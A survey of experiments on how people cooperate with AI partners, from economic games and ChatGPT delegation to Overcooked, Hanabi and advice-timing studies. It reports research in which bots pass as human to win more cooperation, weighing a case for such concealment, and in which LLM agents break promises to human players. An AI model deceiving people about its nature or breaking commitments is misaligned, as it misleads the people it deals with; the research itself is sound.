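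In most other studies, participants had to guess where the machine's money went. Among people who had played without this information, 42% believed that nobody received the money, compared with 18% of 150 others who read the same instructions but did not play. The players may have adopted this belief to make selfishness easier, or afterwards to excuse it. Either way, participants who aren't told who gets the money are probably less generous than people would be to a company's machine if they had its owners or customers in mind.

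The experiment does not settle what happened in Karpus and colleagues' games, because it used neither the Prisoner's Dilemma nor their version of the Trust game. The results also conflict somewhat, since Americans in the 2021 follow-ups still exploited an AI that earned money for an institution, though an unnamed institution may arouse less sympathy than an individual. Japanese participants reported guilt about an AI whose earnings helped nobody, so people can feel they have wronged a machine without believing they have cost anyone money.

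### When a language model decides for someone else

Dvorak, Stumpf and colleagues (2025), in *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions*, made clear who ChatGPT's decisions affected. In their main experiment, 2,905 people played five two-player games in which ChatGPT could decide for one player, who still kept the winnings or bore the loss.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each player earned 5 units if both cooperated and 3 if both defected. If only one defected, that player earned 8 and the other earned 1. Participants also played a Stag Hunt and a Trust game in which player one could send money that was tripled, and player two decided how much of the resulting 6 units to return. In the Ultimatum game, one player offered a share of 10 units, and both got nothing if the other player rejected the offer. In the Coordination game, each player named one of five planets,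 and both earned more if they named the same one. When a partner's use of ChatGPT was disclosed, participants made each decision twice, once in case a human decided for the other side and once in case ChatGPT did.

| Participant's decision | Human decides for the other side | ChatGPT decides for the other side |
|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma: cooperates | 56% | 49% |
| Stag Hunt: cooperates | 76% | 70% |
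| Trust game: sends money | 74% | 62% |
| Trust game: returns, out of 6 | 2.55 | 2.35 |
| Ultimatum game: offers, out of 10 | 4.81 | 4.53 |
| Ultimatum game: lowest offer accepted | 4.12 | 4.17 |
| Coordination game: names the most popular planet | 69% | 60% |

In every game, people treated the other player a little worse when ChatGPT was deciding, even though a real person would bear the consequences. The drops were small compared with the American result in the 2021 Trust game, where cooperation fell by more than half. Their small size fits the finding that most of the penalty disappears when a human benefits, but the studies differ in too many ways for a direct comparison. People also decided for both cases side by side, which may have encouraged them to treat ChatGPT and the human differently.

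Low expectations seem to matter here, although Karpus and colleagues ruled them out in their own study with the Trust game. Nobody can gain by exploiting a partner in the Coordination game, so the drop there must have another cause, most likely that people were less sure which planet ChatGPT would name. Participants also rated AI as less trustworthy and cooperative than people. They were wrong about the Prisoner's Dilemma and the Stag Hunt, where ChatGPT always cooperated, but had some reason for caution in the Trust game, where it returned little. ChatGPT was so cooperative in the Prisoner's Dilemma, the Stag Hunt and the Ultimatum game that its involvement raised average earnings in them, even though people responded to it less generously.

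The slightly higher demands in the Ultimatum game suggest that people expect fairness from machines too. Dolan (2026), in *We'll pay to get revenge on an algorithm*, reports experiments with more than 6,000 participants, who gave up their own money to punish unfair treatment by an algorithm as often as by a human. People can therefore feel less duty towards machines than towards humans and still be as willing to punish them.

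### Open and undisclosed delegation

In some versions of the experiment, participants could let ChatGPT decide for them. When this delegation was disclosed, the other player could respond differently to a human and to ChatGPT. When it was not disclosed, the other player made a single choice without knowing whether the participant or ChatGPT had decided.

Dvorak and colleagues scored people's choices on an index, where higher scores mean choices that tend to raise the players' earnings. Choices scored 0.63 when people knew that their partner had deliberately delegated to ChatGPT, and 0.71 when they knew that the partner had kept the decision. The score was also 0.71 when people did not know whether their partner had delegated. These people behaved as if they were dealing with a human, even though they said afterwards that they expected others to delegate often.

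Participants delegated 38% of their decisions when delegation was disclosed and 41% when it was not. The small difference may mean that some of them expected others to react worse to ChatGPT. The overall rate partly reflects convenience, because participants who delegated did not have to justify their choice in writing.

Undisclosed delegation was also hard to detect. The researchers paid a separate group of 647 people to look at pairs of decisions, one made by a human and one by ChatGPT, and pick out ChatGPT's. When participants saw only the decisions, they did better than chance only in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where they were right 56% of the time. They identified ChatGPT's decisions more often when they saw written justifications, except in the Coordination game.

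People thus cooperate less when they are told that their partner is a machine. Dvorak and colleagues argue that transparency rules such as those in the European Union's AI Act need to be accompanied by measures that raise public trust, such as independent testing of the systems. Their experiment did not try any such measure.

However, people may not always assume the best of an unknown partner. Kube (2026), in *Cooperation and coordination when others may use AI*, studied people who could not consult an AI but were grouped with others who could. Merely knowing that others might use AI made them contribute less to a public goods game, in which players pay into a common pot that grows and is then shared out. Dvorak and colleagues gave every participant a turn with ChatGPT's help and a turn without it, which may have made the arrangement seem fairer.

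In another group experiment, an AI label made no detectable difference. Mutzner, Yasseri and Rauhut (2026), in *Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human–AI Cooperation*, had 236 people play ten rounds of a public goods game in groups of three humans and one bot, with the bot labelled either human or AI. If the label changed average contributions at all, it was by less than 5 of the 100 tokens each player had per round. People mostly responded to what the group had contributed in the previous round. But players saw only the group's total, so they couldn't tell what the bot had contributed. They also couldn't take advantage of the bot without shortchanging the two other humans.

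### What a single anonymous game can show

In a single game with a stranger, the partner cannot retaliate later and no one else will hear about the choice. If people still treat a human better than a machine, fear of the consequences is unlikely to be the reason. The comparison is fair even with small payments, because the temptation is the same with both kinds of partner. But the percentages may not hold for larger sums. Sixty cents is little to give up for a clear conscience, and these studies don't show whether the gap between how people treat humans and machines would grow or shrink at 600 dollars.

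The players were also a select group. Of the 5,618 people who logged in to the 2021 experiments, 48% failed tests meant to screen out bots and inattentive participants, and another 17% dropped out or found no partner. The "AI" in these experiments was a program that cooperated as often as human players had, so the results show how people act when they believe their partner is an AI. Karpus and colleagues collected the data before ChatGPT existed. Dvorak and colleagues used a January 2023 version of ChatGPT and found that people who had used ChatGPT before reacted no better to it than those who had not.

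It is even less certain that results from games apply to daily life. Karpus and colleagues suggest that if their results hold outside the laboratory, driverless taxis will catch on in Tokyo before New York, because drivers and pedestrians in Tokyo will be less inclined to push in front of them. But pushing in front of a taxi delays its passengers and, if a driver misjudges the gap, can cause a crash. Both could make people more considerate than they are towards an AI in a game. On the other hand, drivers who meet the same cautious taxis every day can learn that they always give way, which a single game cannot capture.

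Repeated play and conversation can also make people more willing to cooperate with a machine. *LLM agents overcome the machine penalty when acting fairly* reports that, over ten rounds with messages, people cooperated with fair language-model agents about as much as with humans. In *Playing Against the Machine*, Anwar and Georgalos (2026) found no machine penalty with GPT-5.2 in repeated games once players could chat.

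## Economic games: what makes people cooperate with a machine

Messages helped people and machines cooperate even before language models could write them. *Cooperating with machines* (Crandall, Oudah and colleagues, 2018) compared 25 algorithms for playing repeated games. The best, a learning algorithm called S++, cooperated well with copies of itself, but when it played with people, both sides cooperated in fewer than 30% of rounds. Pairs of people did not cooperate consistently either. The researchers then added short messages to S++ and called the new version S# (pronounced "S sharp").

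### How S# chose strategies and sent messages

S# first works out which deals a game allows. For example, a Prisoner's Dilemma might pay 3 each for mutual cooperation, 1 each for mutual defection, and 5 to a lone defector whose partner gets 0. The players could take 3 each in every round, one of them could always get the 5, or they could alternate between two of these outcomes. S# selects up to five deals and builds two strategies from each. One plays its part of the deal, and the other also punishes a partner who breaks it, until the partner has gained nothing from the breach. S# also has a few other strategies, including one that learns the best response to the partner's past behaviour.

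To choose a strategy, S# uses an aspiration level, α, which is the average payoff per round that it treats as achievable. It considers only strategies that could earn at least this much if the partner went along. After following one for m rounds, it updates α with the average payoff from those rounds, R:

new α = λᵐα + (1 − λᵐ)R

λ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how slowly the aspiration changes. If λᵐ is 0.9, an average payoff of 1 lowers an aspiration of 3 to 2.8. S# generally keeps a strategy that meets its aspiration and tries others when that strategy falls short, so a run of poor payoffs makes it consider less profitable deals.

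The messages came from a fixed list, and each strategy had a script for using them. With a punishing strategy, S# proposed a deal and threatened to punish any breach. It then praised a partner who kept the deal. If the partner broke it, S# complained, announced the punishment and later declared forgiveness. When a partner proposed a deal that could meet S#'s aspiration, S# considered only strategies that fitted the proposal. To avoid exploitation, it gave less weight to proposals from partners who had not kept to earlier ones.

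In the final study, 66 volunteers played three repeated games with each other and with S#. Messages doubled the share of rounds in which both sides cooperated, whether the partner was a person or S#. Two copies of S# cooperated even more often because, unlike many people, S# rarely abandoned cooperation once it was established and usually did what it had announced.

Anwar and Georgalos write that communication helps people cooperate by letting them agree on a plan, bind themselves with promises and renegotiate after a breakdown. A fixed list of phrases was enough for all three. But the volunteers did not know whether they were playing with a person or S#, so the study doesn't show that people would cooperate as readily with a partner they knew to be a machine.

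In *Confronting barriers to human-robot cooperation*, Whiting, Gautam and colleagues (2020) put S# in a visible robot. Forty-five people played 15 rounds of a game in which they and the robot took turns picking blocks worth money. The most profitable fair arrangement was to alternate who got the most valuable set, which required each player to trust the other to give it up next time. A safer arrangement gave both players a moderately valuable set in every round. When the robot gave no signals, people cooperated with it in about 25% of rounds. The rate more than doubled when the robot stated its plans, and also when it showed only emotion and awareness of its surroundings.

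The lack of communication and the robot's strategy probably mattered more than its being a robot. In a further test, ten people played without communication against a person secretly following S#'s instructions, and cooperation broke down in much the same way. Pairs of people who couldn't communicate had usually settled for the safer arrangement, while S# kept playing for more. Ten people are too few to rule out some effect of the robot's identity. Cooperation also did not always benefit both sides equally. Over all conditions, the robot earned 90 cents a round and its human partners earned 61.

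### Selfish, cooperative and fair language models

A language model can write its own messages instead of choosing from a list. *LLM agents overcome the machine penalty when acting fairly* (Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied 1,152 students in three Chinese cities, who played ten rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma for money. In each round, they had a new partner and exchanged free-form messages twice before choosing whether to cooperate. The results below come from the half of the students who knew whether their partners were humans or "intelligent machines".

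The machine partners ran on GPT-4 and differed only in the persona the researchers gave them. The selfish agent pursued its own payoff, and the cooperative agent sought the best joint result. The fair agent balanced its own interest against the common one, with a slight preference for its own. The researchers did not instruct any agent to cooperate, defect or break a promise.

Only the fair agent drew about as much cooperation as a human partner did. The table compares each agent with human partners. The cooperation column uses Cohen's d, the gap between two averages measured in standard deviations. The next column uses Cohen's h, which compares two percentages. An h of 0.23 means a gap of at most 11 percentage points, 0.47 at most 23, and 0.72 at most 35.

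| Agent | Participants' cooperation (d) | Promises participants broke (h) | Promises the agent broke |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fair | −0.11 | +0.23 | about 10% |
| Cooperative | −0.52 | +0.47 | almost none |
| Selfish | −0.97 | +0.72 | about 70% |

The percentages in the last column follow from the published effect sizes, on the assumption that the cooperative agents kept all their promises.

The small gap for the fair agent could easily be due to chance, but with 144 people in each group, the data would also fit a true shortfall of up to about a third of a standard deviation. Participants reached agreements to cooperate more often with fair agents than with other people (h = 0.20), but they also broke more of them, so some of the machine penalty remained. These two differences roughly cancelled out, and overall cooperation was about the same as with other people.

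Trust doesn't explain the pattern well. Participants rated both the fair and the cooperative agents as more trustworthy than human partners, yet they cooperated less with the cooperative ones. Here again, an attitude reported on a questionnaire failed to predict behaviour. Ratings of an agent's intelligence predicted cooperation better.

The best predictor of cooperation was how often participants thought others cooperated. After the last round, participants estimated how often others in the same condition had cooperated, and earned a bonus if they were correct. Estimates were highest for the fair agent, by 0.65 standard deviations over the human condition, 0.52 over the cooperative agent and 1.37 over the selfish one. With the cooperative agent, participants were split on whether others would return its generosity or exploit it.

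Wang and colleagues conclude that fair agents established cooperation as a social norm. The evidence for this is weak, because people playing with agents never saw another participant's choice and had to guess what others did. Those who cooperated might have assumed that most people would because they had done so themselves, rather than cooperating because they believed others would.

### Do broken promises help?

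The paper makes the surprising claim that participants cooperated most when the agents occasionally broke their promises. When the researchers plotted each participant's cooperation against how often the agents broke promises, cooperation rose until the breach rate reached about 18%, based on their coefficients, and then fell. They suggest that people cooperate with a partner who is willing to cooperate but ready to stop when others don't, and that the fair agent, which occasionally broke its promises, fitted this human pattern best.

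The curve combines three personas that differed in much besides their breach rates, so it does not show that breaking a promise now and then makes people cooperate more. Most of the points near zero come from the cooperative agents and most of those at the high end from the selfish agents. A peak in between could therefore appear because people liked something else about the fair agent, such as messages that made a better case for cooperation. The researchers call their findings correlational.

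A proper test would keep the persona and messages the same and randomly vary only whether the agent breaks agreements. It should also separate unprovoked breaches from refusals to cooperate with someone who seems about to defect. Human annotators judged that the fair agents mostly broke agreements to avoid risk or an unequal result. If people respond well to a partner who won't be exploited, developers could give a model a character that is open about the conditions for its cooperation, without having it break promises.

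The cooperative agent's poor performance is easier to explain. Participants who met one cooperative machine after another could learn that defecting against them was safe, and some evidently did. This resembles the algorithm exploitation in the single games and suggests that unconditional generosity is a poor way to win people's cooperation.

### Rewards and punishments

Another way to discourage exploitation is to penalize it. *Rewards and punishments help humans overcome biases against cooperation partners* (Makovi, Bonnefon and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 1,988 people in the United States. Participants played 20 rounds of a public goods game in groups of four. In each round, they each received 20 tokens and chose how many to put in a common pot, which the researchers multiplied by 1.6 and divided equally. Each token in the pot therefore earned the group 1.6 tokens but returned only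 0.4 to the player who gave it.

All the players were human, but the researchers told some that their three partners were machines. A real machine might have played differently from a person, so the deception ensured that any difference in contributions came from what people believed about their partners. In some versions, players could pay 4 tokens after each round to give another player 12 or to take 12 away. The table gives 95% confidence intervals for how much less people contributed when they believed their partners were machines.

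| What players could see and do | Machine penalty, in tokens |
|---|---|
| See the group's total only | 2.4 to 4.0 |
| See each player's contribution | 1.5 to 5.8 |
| See contributions and reward | 2.2 to 5.9 |
| See contributions and punish | 1.0 to 4.2 |
| See contributions and do either | −1.5 to 2.3 |

Rewards alone or punishments alone raised contributions in both kinds of group, so the gap between them remained. When rewards and punishments were both available, the researchers could no longer detect a gap, although the data were still consistent with one of up to about two tokens.

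When people had both rewards and punishments instead of just one, the gap closed as contributions rose by 1.8 tokens in groups with supposed machines and fell by about 1 token in groups known to be human. The fall could be chance, but if it was real, it accounts for about a third of the change in the gap. Makovi and colleagues recommend either rewards or punishments alone for raising cooperation across the board, and both together for closing the gap.

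They also looked for a reason the combination worked. When only rewards were available, people who had just received two or three from supposed machines contributed less in the next round, as if testing whether they could earn the same rewards for less. With supposed humans, they kept their contributions steady. This drop disappeared once punishment was also possible. Players used only 2% to 4% of their opportunities to punish, so the threat must have mattered more than the punishment itself. But the researchers noticed this pattern only after seeing the data, and they have not yet tested it in a new experiment.

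The penalty also seems to depend on whether any humans are in the group. In an additional version without rewards or punishments, participants who believed only one or two of their partners were machines contributed as much as those in all-human groups. This fits Mutzner and colleagues' result for groups with one bot.

### Giving the AI a gender

Designers often give machines human features, such as a woman's voice or name, to make them more likeable. Bazazi, Karpus and Yasseri (2025), in *AI's assigned gender affects human-AI cooperation*, tested whether the way people treat men and women carries over to AI. In the main part of their experiment, 402 people in the United Kingdom played eight single rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma, each with a new partner described as human or AI and given one of four gender labels. Participants also predicted each partner's choice. A computer actually made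 the partners' choices at random.

| Partner's gender label | Cooperated with "human" | Cooperated with "AI" |
|---|---|---|
| Female | 62.2% | 55.0% |
| Non-binary | 52.5% | 47.5% |
| No gender | 49.0% | 48.5% |
| Male | 39.1% | 40.3% |

The partner's gender label affected cooperation more than whether the partner was labeled human or AI. In both cases, people cooperated most with female partners and least with male ones. The difference between humans and AIs was significant only for female partners (p = 0.038), and with four such comparisons, this result could be due to chance.

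Participants cooperated with humans 50.7% of the time and with AIs 47.8%, a gap that was not significant. Their motives for defecting differed more, judging by what they predicted their partners would do. They expected cooperation but defected anyway in about 21% of games with AIs and 15% of games with humans. They expected defection and defected too in about 31% of games with AIs and 35% with humans. People were more willing to exploit the AIs but less afraid of being exploited by them, and these two tendencies largely offset each other.

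Among participants who defected against a female partner, 49% had expected her to cooperate, compared with 18% of those who defected against a male partner. This kind of exploitation was most common with female AIs. A female label may therefore make people more likely both to cooperate with an AI and to exploit it. Bazazi and colleagues worry that such behaviour could reinforce bad habits towards women, although their experiment did not track how participants later treated people.

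According to the paper's abstract, people distrusted male AIs more than male humans, but in the detailed results, defection out of distrust was most common with male humans. The researchers also suggest that gender labels made the AIs seem more human and so reduced the usual machine penalty. Testing this would require comparing the same AIs with and without gender cues.

### Disclosing that a partner is a machine

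A machine could avoid the penalty by passing as human. In *Behavioural evidence for a transparency–efficiency tradeoff in human–machine cooperation*, Ishowo-Oloko, Bonnefon and colleagues (2019) measured how much it would gain. They had 698 people in the United States and Canada play at least 50 rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma with either another person or S++, the algorithm without messages. They told about half of the participants the truth about their partner and told the others that a human was a bot or that a bot was human.

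Counting both correctly and incorrectly labelled partners, participants cooperated in 46% of rounds with bots and 41% with humans. Cooperation between people declined over the game, while S++, the bots' algorithm, kept it steady by rewarding cooperation, forgiving occasional lapses and punishing persistent defection. But people cooperated about ten percentage points less when they believed their partner was a bot, which cancelled the algorithm's advantage. They cooperated more with a bot they took for human than with a real human. Cooperation with a disclosed bot was lower for much of the game and caught up only because cooperation between people had declined.

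The label made no detectable difference in the first round. By the second and third rounds, people were responding less cooperatively to a supposed bot than to a supposed human, even when both had made the same previous moves. The bias persisted as people gained experience. The researchers told another 190 people that players do better if they treat the bot as a human, but this advice had no visible effect. The algorithm's learning may have made matters worse, since its aspiration level fell further when people knew it was a bot, which made it less likely to aim for mutual cooperation.

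The case for concealment is that both sides might benefit, since people who cooperated more with a bot also tended to earn more (r = 0.58). The objection is that concealment deceives people about whom they are dealing with. They also cannot agree to it at the time, because a bot that asked permission to pass as human would give itself away. Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues conclude that people would have to accept concealment in advance, as a general policy. They compare it to orchestras that audition musicians behind a screen, but acknowledge that hidden bots are harder to justify because they may offend people's dignity. Unlike people dealing with a hidden bot, the jury can also see the screen and knows what information it has agreed to go without.

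The ethicist Brent Mittelstadt told Nature Middle East (2019) that he hoped people would have a "right to know" they are dealing with a bot in most situations, or at least wherever the interaction could cause material or psychological harm. Under such a rule, a bot could go undisclosed in a harmless game but not in a salary negotiation.

Wang and colleagues found human levels of cooperation with fair agents that participants knew to be machines, which weakens the practical case for concealment. They told the other half of their students only that their partners were "intelligent machines or humans", and fair agents again did about as well as human partners. But they did not tell anyone that an agent was human. In the earlier experiment, a bot that passed as human drew more cooperation than real humans did, and a fair agent might do so too. How much disclosure reduces cooperation with a fair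 agent, if at all, therefore remains unknown.

Any gain from hiding that a partner is a machine may also shrink as the practice spreads, because it depends on people giving unknown partners the benefit of the doubt. Kube's public goods experiment suggests that people who expect hidden machines may become warier of everyone they can't identify, including other humans.

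## Working alongside an AI teammate on a shared goal

Partners can fail to cooperate even when neither could gain by cheating. Two people who meet in a narrow corridor both want to get past, but if they step to the same side, they block each other. Either side works if each person correctly predicts what the other will do. People often solve such problems by following conventions, but an AI that has practised only with other AIs may have learned different ones.

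*On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) explains why competitive games such as Go had not exposed this problem. A program that expects a perfect opponent does at least as well as planned when a human opponent makes a mistake, but one that expects a perfect partner can do much worse than planned when a human partner makes one. In the paper's example, the AI makes a move that will earn both players 8 points if the human replies well, but the human replies badly and they get 1.

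### Training with a model of people

Carroll and colleagues tested this in a simplified version of the video game Overcooked, in which two cooks share a small kitchen. The cooks put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup to cook, put it in a dish and serve it. Each soup earns the team 20 points, so the players have the same goal. But they can get in each other's way, and they have to divide the work without talking.

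Developers often train game-playing agents by self-play, in which an agent plays with copies of itself and training strengthens whatever behaviour earns points. These agents did very well with their copies but were inflexible with people. In a game kitchen with two pots, they used only the top one, and sometimes stood waiting for the human to serve soup from it while the human was filling the other. In a ring-shaped kitchen, they usually acted as if everyone would go round in one direction, and kept bumping into their human partner until the partner gave way.

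The researchers therefore trained another agent to play with an imitation human:

1. They recorded pairs of people playing, and kept 12 to 17 games for each of five kitchens.
2. They trained a neural network on half of the recordings to predict what a person would do next in any situation.
3. They made this network the second cook and trained a new agent to earn as many points as possible with it. The new agent began with self-play and gradually switched to the imitation human.
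4. They trained a second imitation human on the other half of the recordings and used it to test the agents.

Sixty people then each played in all five kitchens with one type of agent. The agent trained with the imitation human scored higher than the self-play agents in three kitchens and about as well as the best of them in the other two. Its advantage was smaller than in the tests with the imitation human, probably because real people learned to work around the self-play agents' habits. A team can therefore score reasonably well even when only the human is adapting.

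The imitation human also behaved less predictably than a self-play partner, so the agent may have learned to handle varied behavior in general rather than human behavior in particular. Carroll and colleagues thought this unlikely but could not rule it out.

### Training with varied partners

A later experiment made that explanation more plausible. In *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021) used a two-stage method called Fictitious Co-Play. They first trained 32 agents separately by self-play, each from a different random starting point so that the agents could develop different habits. They saved three versions of each agent: untrained, halfway to its final score, and fully trained. In the second stage, they trained a new agent to do as well as possible with all 96 of these partners. The partners no longer learned, so the new agent had to adapt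 to them.

In the test, 114 people played 20 one-minute games with agents trained by different methods, including Carroll and colleagues' method. Teams with the Fictitious Co-Play agent served the most soups, and participants preferred it to all the other agents. When the agent was trained without the less skilled partners, its average with an imitation human fell from 10.6 soups to 4.7.

An agent can thus learn to work well with people without recordings of them. The comparison with the older method may be slightly unfair, though, because Strouse and colleagues recorded only five human games per kitchen, about a third as many as Carroll and colleagues.

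Varied training partners help only if they cover what people want to do. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) describes a person who dislikes onions and wants to make only tomato soup. A Fictitious Co-Play agent ignored this preference and made worthless soups that mixed onions and tomatoes. *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) trained an agent to handle a range of conventions and tested it with 25 people. In the ring-shaped kitchen, they scored higher with this agent than with an expert human partner, though the evidence for the difference was modest (p = 0.045).

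### When people dislike a partner that scores well

In the card game Hanabi, two players build five coloured piles, each running from 1 to 5, for a maximum of 25 points. Players see their partner's cards but not their own. On each turn, a player can play a card, discard one, or give a hint that points out all of the partner's cards of one colour or number. Hints are limited, so good players need to work out why their partner gave a particular one.

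Agents trained by self-play invent private codes for giving hints in the card game Hanabi. Carroll and colleagues mention agents that used the hint "red" or "yellow" to mean that the partner's newest card was safe to play. In *The Hanabi Challenge* (2019), learning agents from separate training runs scored barely above zero when paired with each other.

*Evaluation of Human-AI Teams for Learned and Rule-Based Agents in Hanabi* (Siu, Peña and colleagues, 2021) compared an agent trained by Other-Play, a method designed to prevent such codes, with SmartBot, which follows rules written by a programmer. In earlier studies, the Other-Play agent had averaged 24.1 points with itself and 22.5 with other agents, but only 15.8 with people. Twenty-nine people played three games with each agent without knowing which was which.

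Scores with SmartBot and Other-Play did not differ significantly, although with so few people a real difference could have gone unnoticed. Participants still strongly preferred SmartBot. They also trusted it more, said they understood it better and thought it was the better player. One person scored 70 points over three games with Other-Play and 35 with SmartBot, yet expressed the strongest possible preference for SmartBot.

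Experienced players rated Other-Play much lower than beginners did, while the two groups rated SmartBot about the same. Siu and colleagues suggest that experts rely on recognising familiar situations, which is hard with a partner whose moves make no sense to them. After Other-Play failed to act on several hints, one participant complained, "I gave him information and he just throws it away".

The same team's larger follow-up, *In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates* (2025), looked for measurable properties that make people like an agent more or less as a teammate. The researchers scored Hanabi agents on measures that need no human players, including how well the agents performed, and then compared those scores with the preferences of 241 people in an experiment. A measure that predicted preferences well would let developers screen agents before testing them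 with people.

Team scores in Overcooked also don't always reflect which agent people prefer. Strouse and colleagues' participants preferred the agent trained with an imitation human to one trained alongside a changing group of other agents, even though they served about as many soups with each. Researchers now commonly ask about such preferences. *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (2026) had 73 people play Overcooked with six types of agent and asked them after each game whether the agent had adapted to them and whether it had often got in their way.

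### Warmth and competence

People may say they prefer one agent and still be willing to play with either. In *Warmth and Competence in Human-Agent Cooperation*, McKee, Bai and Fiske (2022) therefore gave participants the chance to leave. Their game, Coins, is a social dilemma rather than a shared task. Two players collect coloured coins. Every coin earns its collector one point, but collecting a coin of the other player's colour takes two points from that player. The researchers trained selfish agents and agents that also valued the other player's score, and made versions of both that moved clumsily.

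In the last of three experiments, which used an adjusted points system, 301 people played one round with one agent. They rated how warm and competent it seemed, then chose whether to play the next round with it or alone. The ratings accounted for about 24% of the variation in their choices, compared with 10% for the participants' own scores. People were more likely to stay with an agent that seemed warm, but its apparent competence made no detectable difference.

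In the first two experiments, which asked people to compare agents, participants tended to prefer the less competent of two equally warm agents. McKee and colleagues had not expected this and leave the cause open. Participants may have preferred less competent agents because a skilled rival in Coins reaches more of the coins first. In Overcooked, a partner's skill earns points for both players, so the preference probably wouldn't carry over.

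Participants' comments also complicate the earlier findings on algorithm exploitation. Many said they felt guilty about taking coins from the generous agents. Selfish agents made people angry, and one participant wanted to download the program's code and erase the character.

### Language models as teammates

Language models can produce explanations for their answers, but people working with them still have to decide when to rely on them. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) studied this in 24 trivia matches that teamed 23 expert human players with 16 AI agents. The humans could let an AI answer for the team or consider its suggestion and decide for themselves. The teams did better than either the humans or the AIs alone.

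The humans missed correct suggestions in about 4% of the cases where they could have benefited and accepted misleading ones in 1.5%. But they missed a correct suggestion 60.7% of the time when another AI suggestion supported their own wrong answer. The models' confidence ratings mattered most when human and AI disagreed, but in those cases they were barely better than chance at showing whether the AI was right.

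### When an assistant should offer help unasked

If people often misjudge when they need help, an assistant could offer it without being asked. But unwanted offers are annoying, and people may switch the assistant off, so that it can't help them when they need it. Researchers at the University of California, Irvine, have studied how to balance these risks.

Steyvers and Mayer (2025), in *When not to help*, model a person who makes a series of decisions, some familiar and some unfamiliar. The person's engagement, θ, is the probability that they follow advice when the assistant gives it. Engagement falls when the advice was unnecessary because the person would have been right anyway:

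new θ = (1 − η)θ

It rises when advice prevents a mistake, and also when the person makes a mistake, with or without advice:

new θ = θ + η(1 − θ)

Here η sets how quickly engagement changes. If the person decides correctly without advice, θ stays the same.

Suppose η is 0.3 and the person is always right on familiar decisions but only 30% of the time on unfamiliar ones. If they start fully engaged (θ = 1), three unnecessary pieces of advice reduce θ to 0.34. On the next unfamiliar decision, they have a 34% chance of following the assistant's advice, which is always correct in this model. Otherwise they decide alone, so their overall chance of being right is 54%. That chance would have been 100% if the assistant had not given the unnecessary advice.

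The assistant cannot see θ directly, so it estimates θ from how familiar each decision is and whether the person gets it right. It then looks several steps ahead to judge whether giving advice now is worth the loss of attention later. This kind of problem is called a partially observable Markov decision process. Steyvers and Mayer compared this strategy with always giving advice and with never giving it. The table shows the share of decisions that simulated people got right.

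| Simulated person | Timed advice | Always advises | Never advises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right on 100% of familiar and 30% of unfamiliar decisions | 86.6% | 83.6% | 65.1% |
| Same, but engagement changes more slowly (η = 0.1) | 87.0% | 80.9% | 65.1% |
| Right on 100% of familiar and 70% of unfamiliar decisions | 89.4% | 88.9% | 85.0% |
| Right on 80% of familiar and 30% of unfamiliar decisions | 78.2% | 78.2% | 55.1% |

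Timing matters most when engagement recovers slowly. In the last row, the person needs help even with familiar decisions, so the best strategy is to advise every time. These results come entirely from simulations, and a real assistant would also lose people's attention by giving wrong advice.

*A Cognitive Framework for Strategic AI Communication* (Mayer and Steyvers, 2025) tested real people with a deliberately annoying assistant. The 198 participants judged which column of a moving grid produced the most black squares. Some had no AI, some could ask for help, and others got pop-ups offering help on every trial, on a random half of trials or on the hardest half. The pop-ups forced people to wait, and the AI's advice was right 80% of the time.

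People took the advice too often on easy trials and too rarely on hard ones. The groups with AI gave fewer correct answers per minute than the group without it, although they could have beaten that group by using the AI only when it was worth the wait. People were more likely to turn the assistant off when pop-ups had recently been frequent, and more likely to turn it back on when trials were difficult.

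Similar complaints came up in *Oops, Not Now* (2026), a small study of a game assistant. Four of the ten players disliked the assistant's interruptions, though they rarely objected to its advice.

*Please Don't Turn Me Off* (Mayer, 2026) reports that advice people see as irrelevant can lead them to switch the assistant off, and that they are slow to switch it back on even when its advice would clearly help. Mayer has since built a model of these on/off decisions to help an assistant choose when to speak. The 2025 simulations probably understate the harm of an irrelevant interruption, because the assistant could always speak again and a single mistake revived some of the person's interest.

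## Advice experiments: confidence stated in numbers and words

An assistant that offers advice at the right moment can still mislead people if it sounds confident about an uncertain answer. In most of the advice experiments described so far, a program attached a confidence score to each answer, and the researchers decided how informative that score was. Chatbots mostly reply in sentences, so readers have to judge from the wording how much to trust them.

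### What readers infer from an explanation

A language model writes by calculating a probability for every possible next word. When it answers a multiple-choice question, the probability it gives to its chosen letter can serve as a measure of its internal confidence. People who read the answer don't normally see this probability.

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024), a study led by the cognitive scientist Mark Steyvers, measured how well the wording of a model's answers conveys its internal confidence. The 301 participants read answers and explanations from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o, and estimated how likely each answer was to be right. The researchers compared these estimates with the models' internal confidence using two measures. The calibration gap is the difference between the reader's confidence in an answer and the model's. If a model gives its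 answer a probability of 55%, and a reader puts it at 80% after seeing a fluent explanation, the gap is 25 percentage points. The discrimination gap is the difference in metacognitive sensitivity, meaning how much better the model's internal confidence separates right answers from wrong ones than the reader's estimates do.

When the models explained their answers in their default style, people overestimated how often the answers were right. Longer explanations made people more confident, even when the extra length did not improve accuracy. The researchers then had the models write explanations in more and less certain tones. Matching the tone to the models' internal confidence, so that less confident answers got more doubtful wording, narrowed both gaps. Some of the readers' misjudgment therefore came from the default wording, which left out information contained in the models' probabilities.

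However, wording that matches a model's internal confidence still misleads readers when the model is confident in a falsehood, such as when it gives a false claim a probability of 95%. All three models are also now old.

In *Illusions of Confidence in Artificial Systems* (2023), Colombatto and Fleming asked people to judge how confident human and artificial agents were in their decisions. People attributed more confidence to the artificial agents, even when both behaved identically. If this carries over to chatbots, people will take an unhedged answer from a chatbot as more certain than the same answer from a person.

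In *"I'm Not Sure, But..."*, Kim and colleagues (2024) had 404 people answer medical questions, some of whom had help from a fictional AI search engine. When the engine's answers opened with a first-person hedge like the one in the title, people agreed with them less often and got more questions right. An exploratory analysis indicated that they improved because they relied less on the engine's wrong answers, though they still accepted some of them. Impersonal hedges such as "It's not clear, but..." had weaker effects that were not statistically significant.

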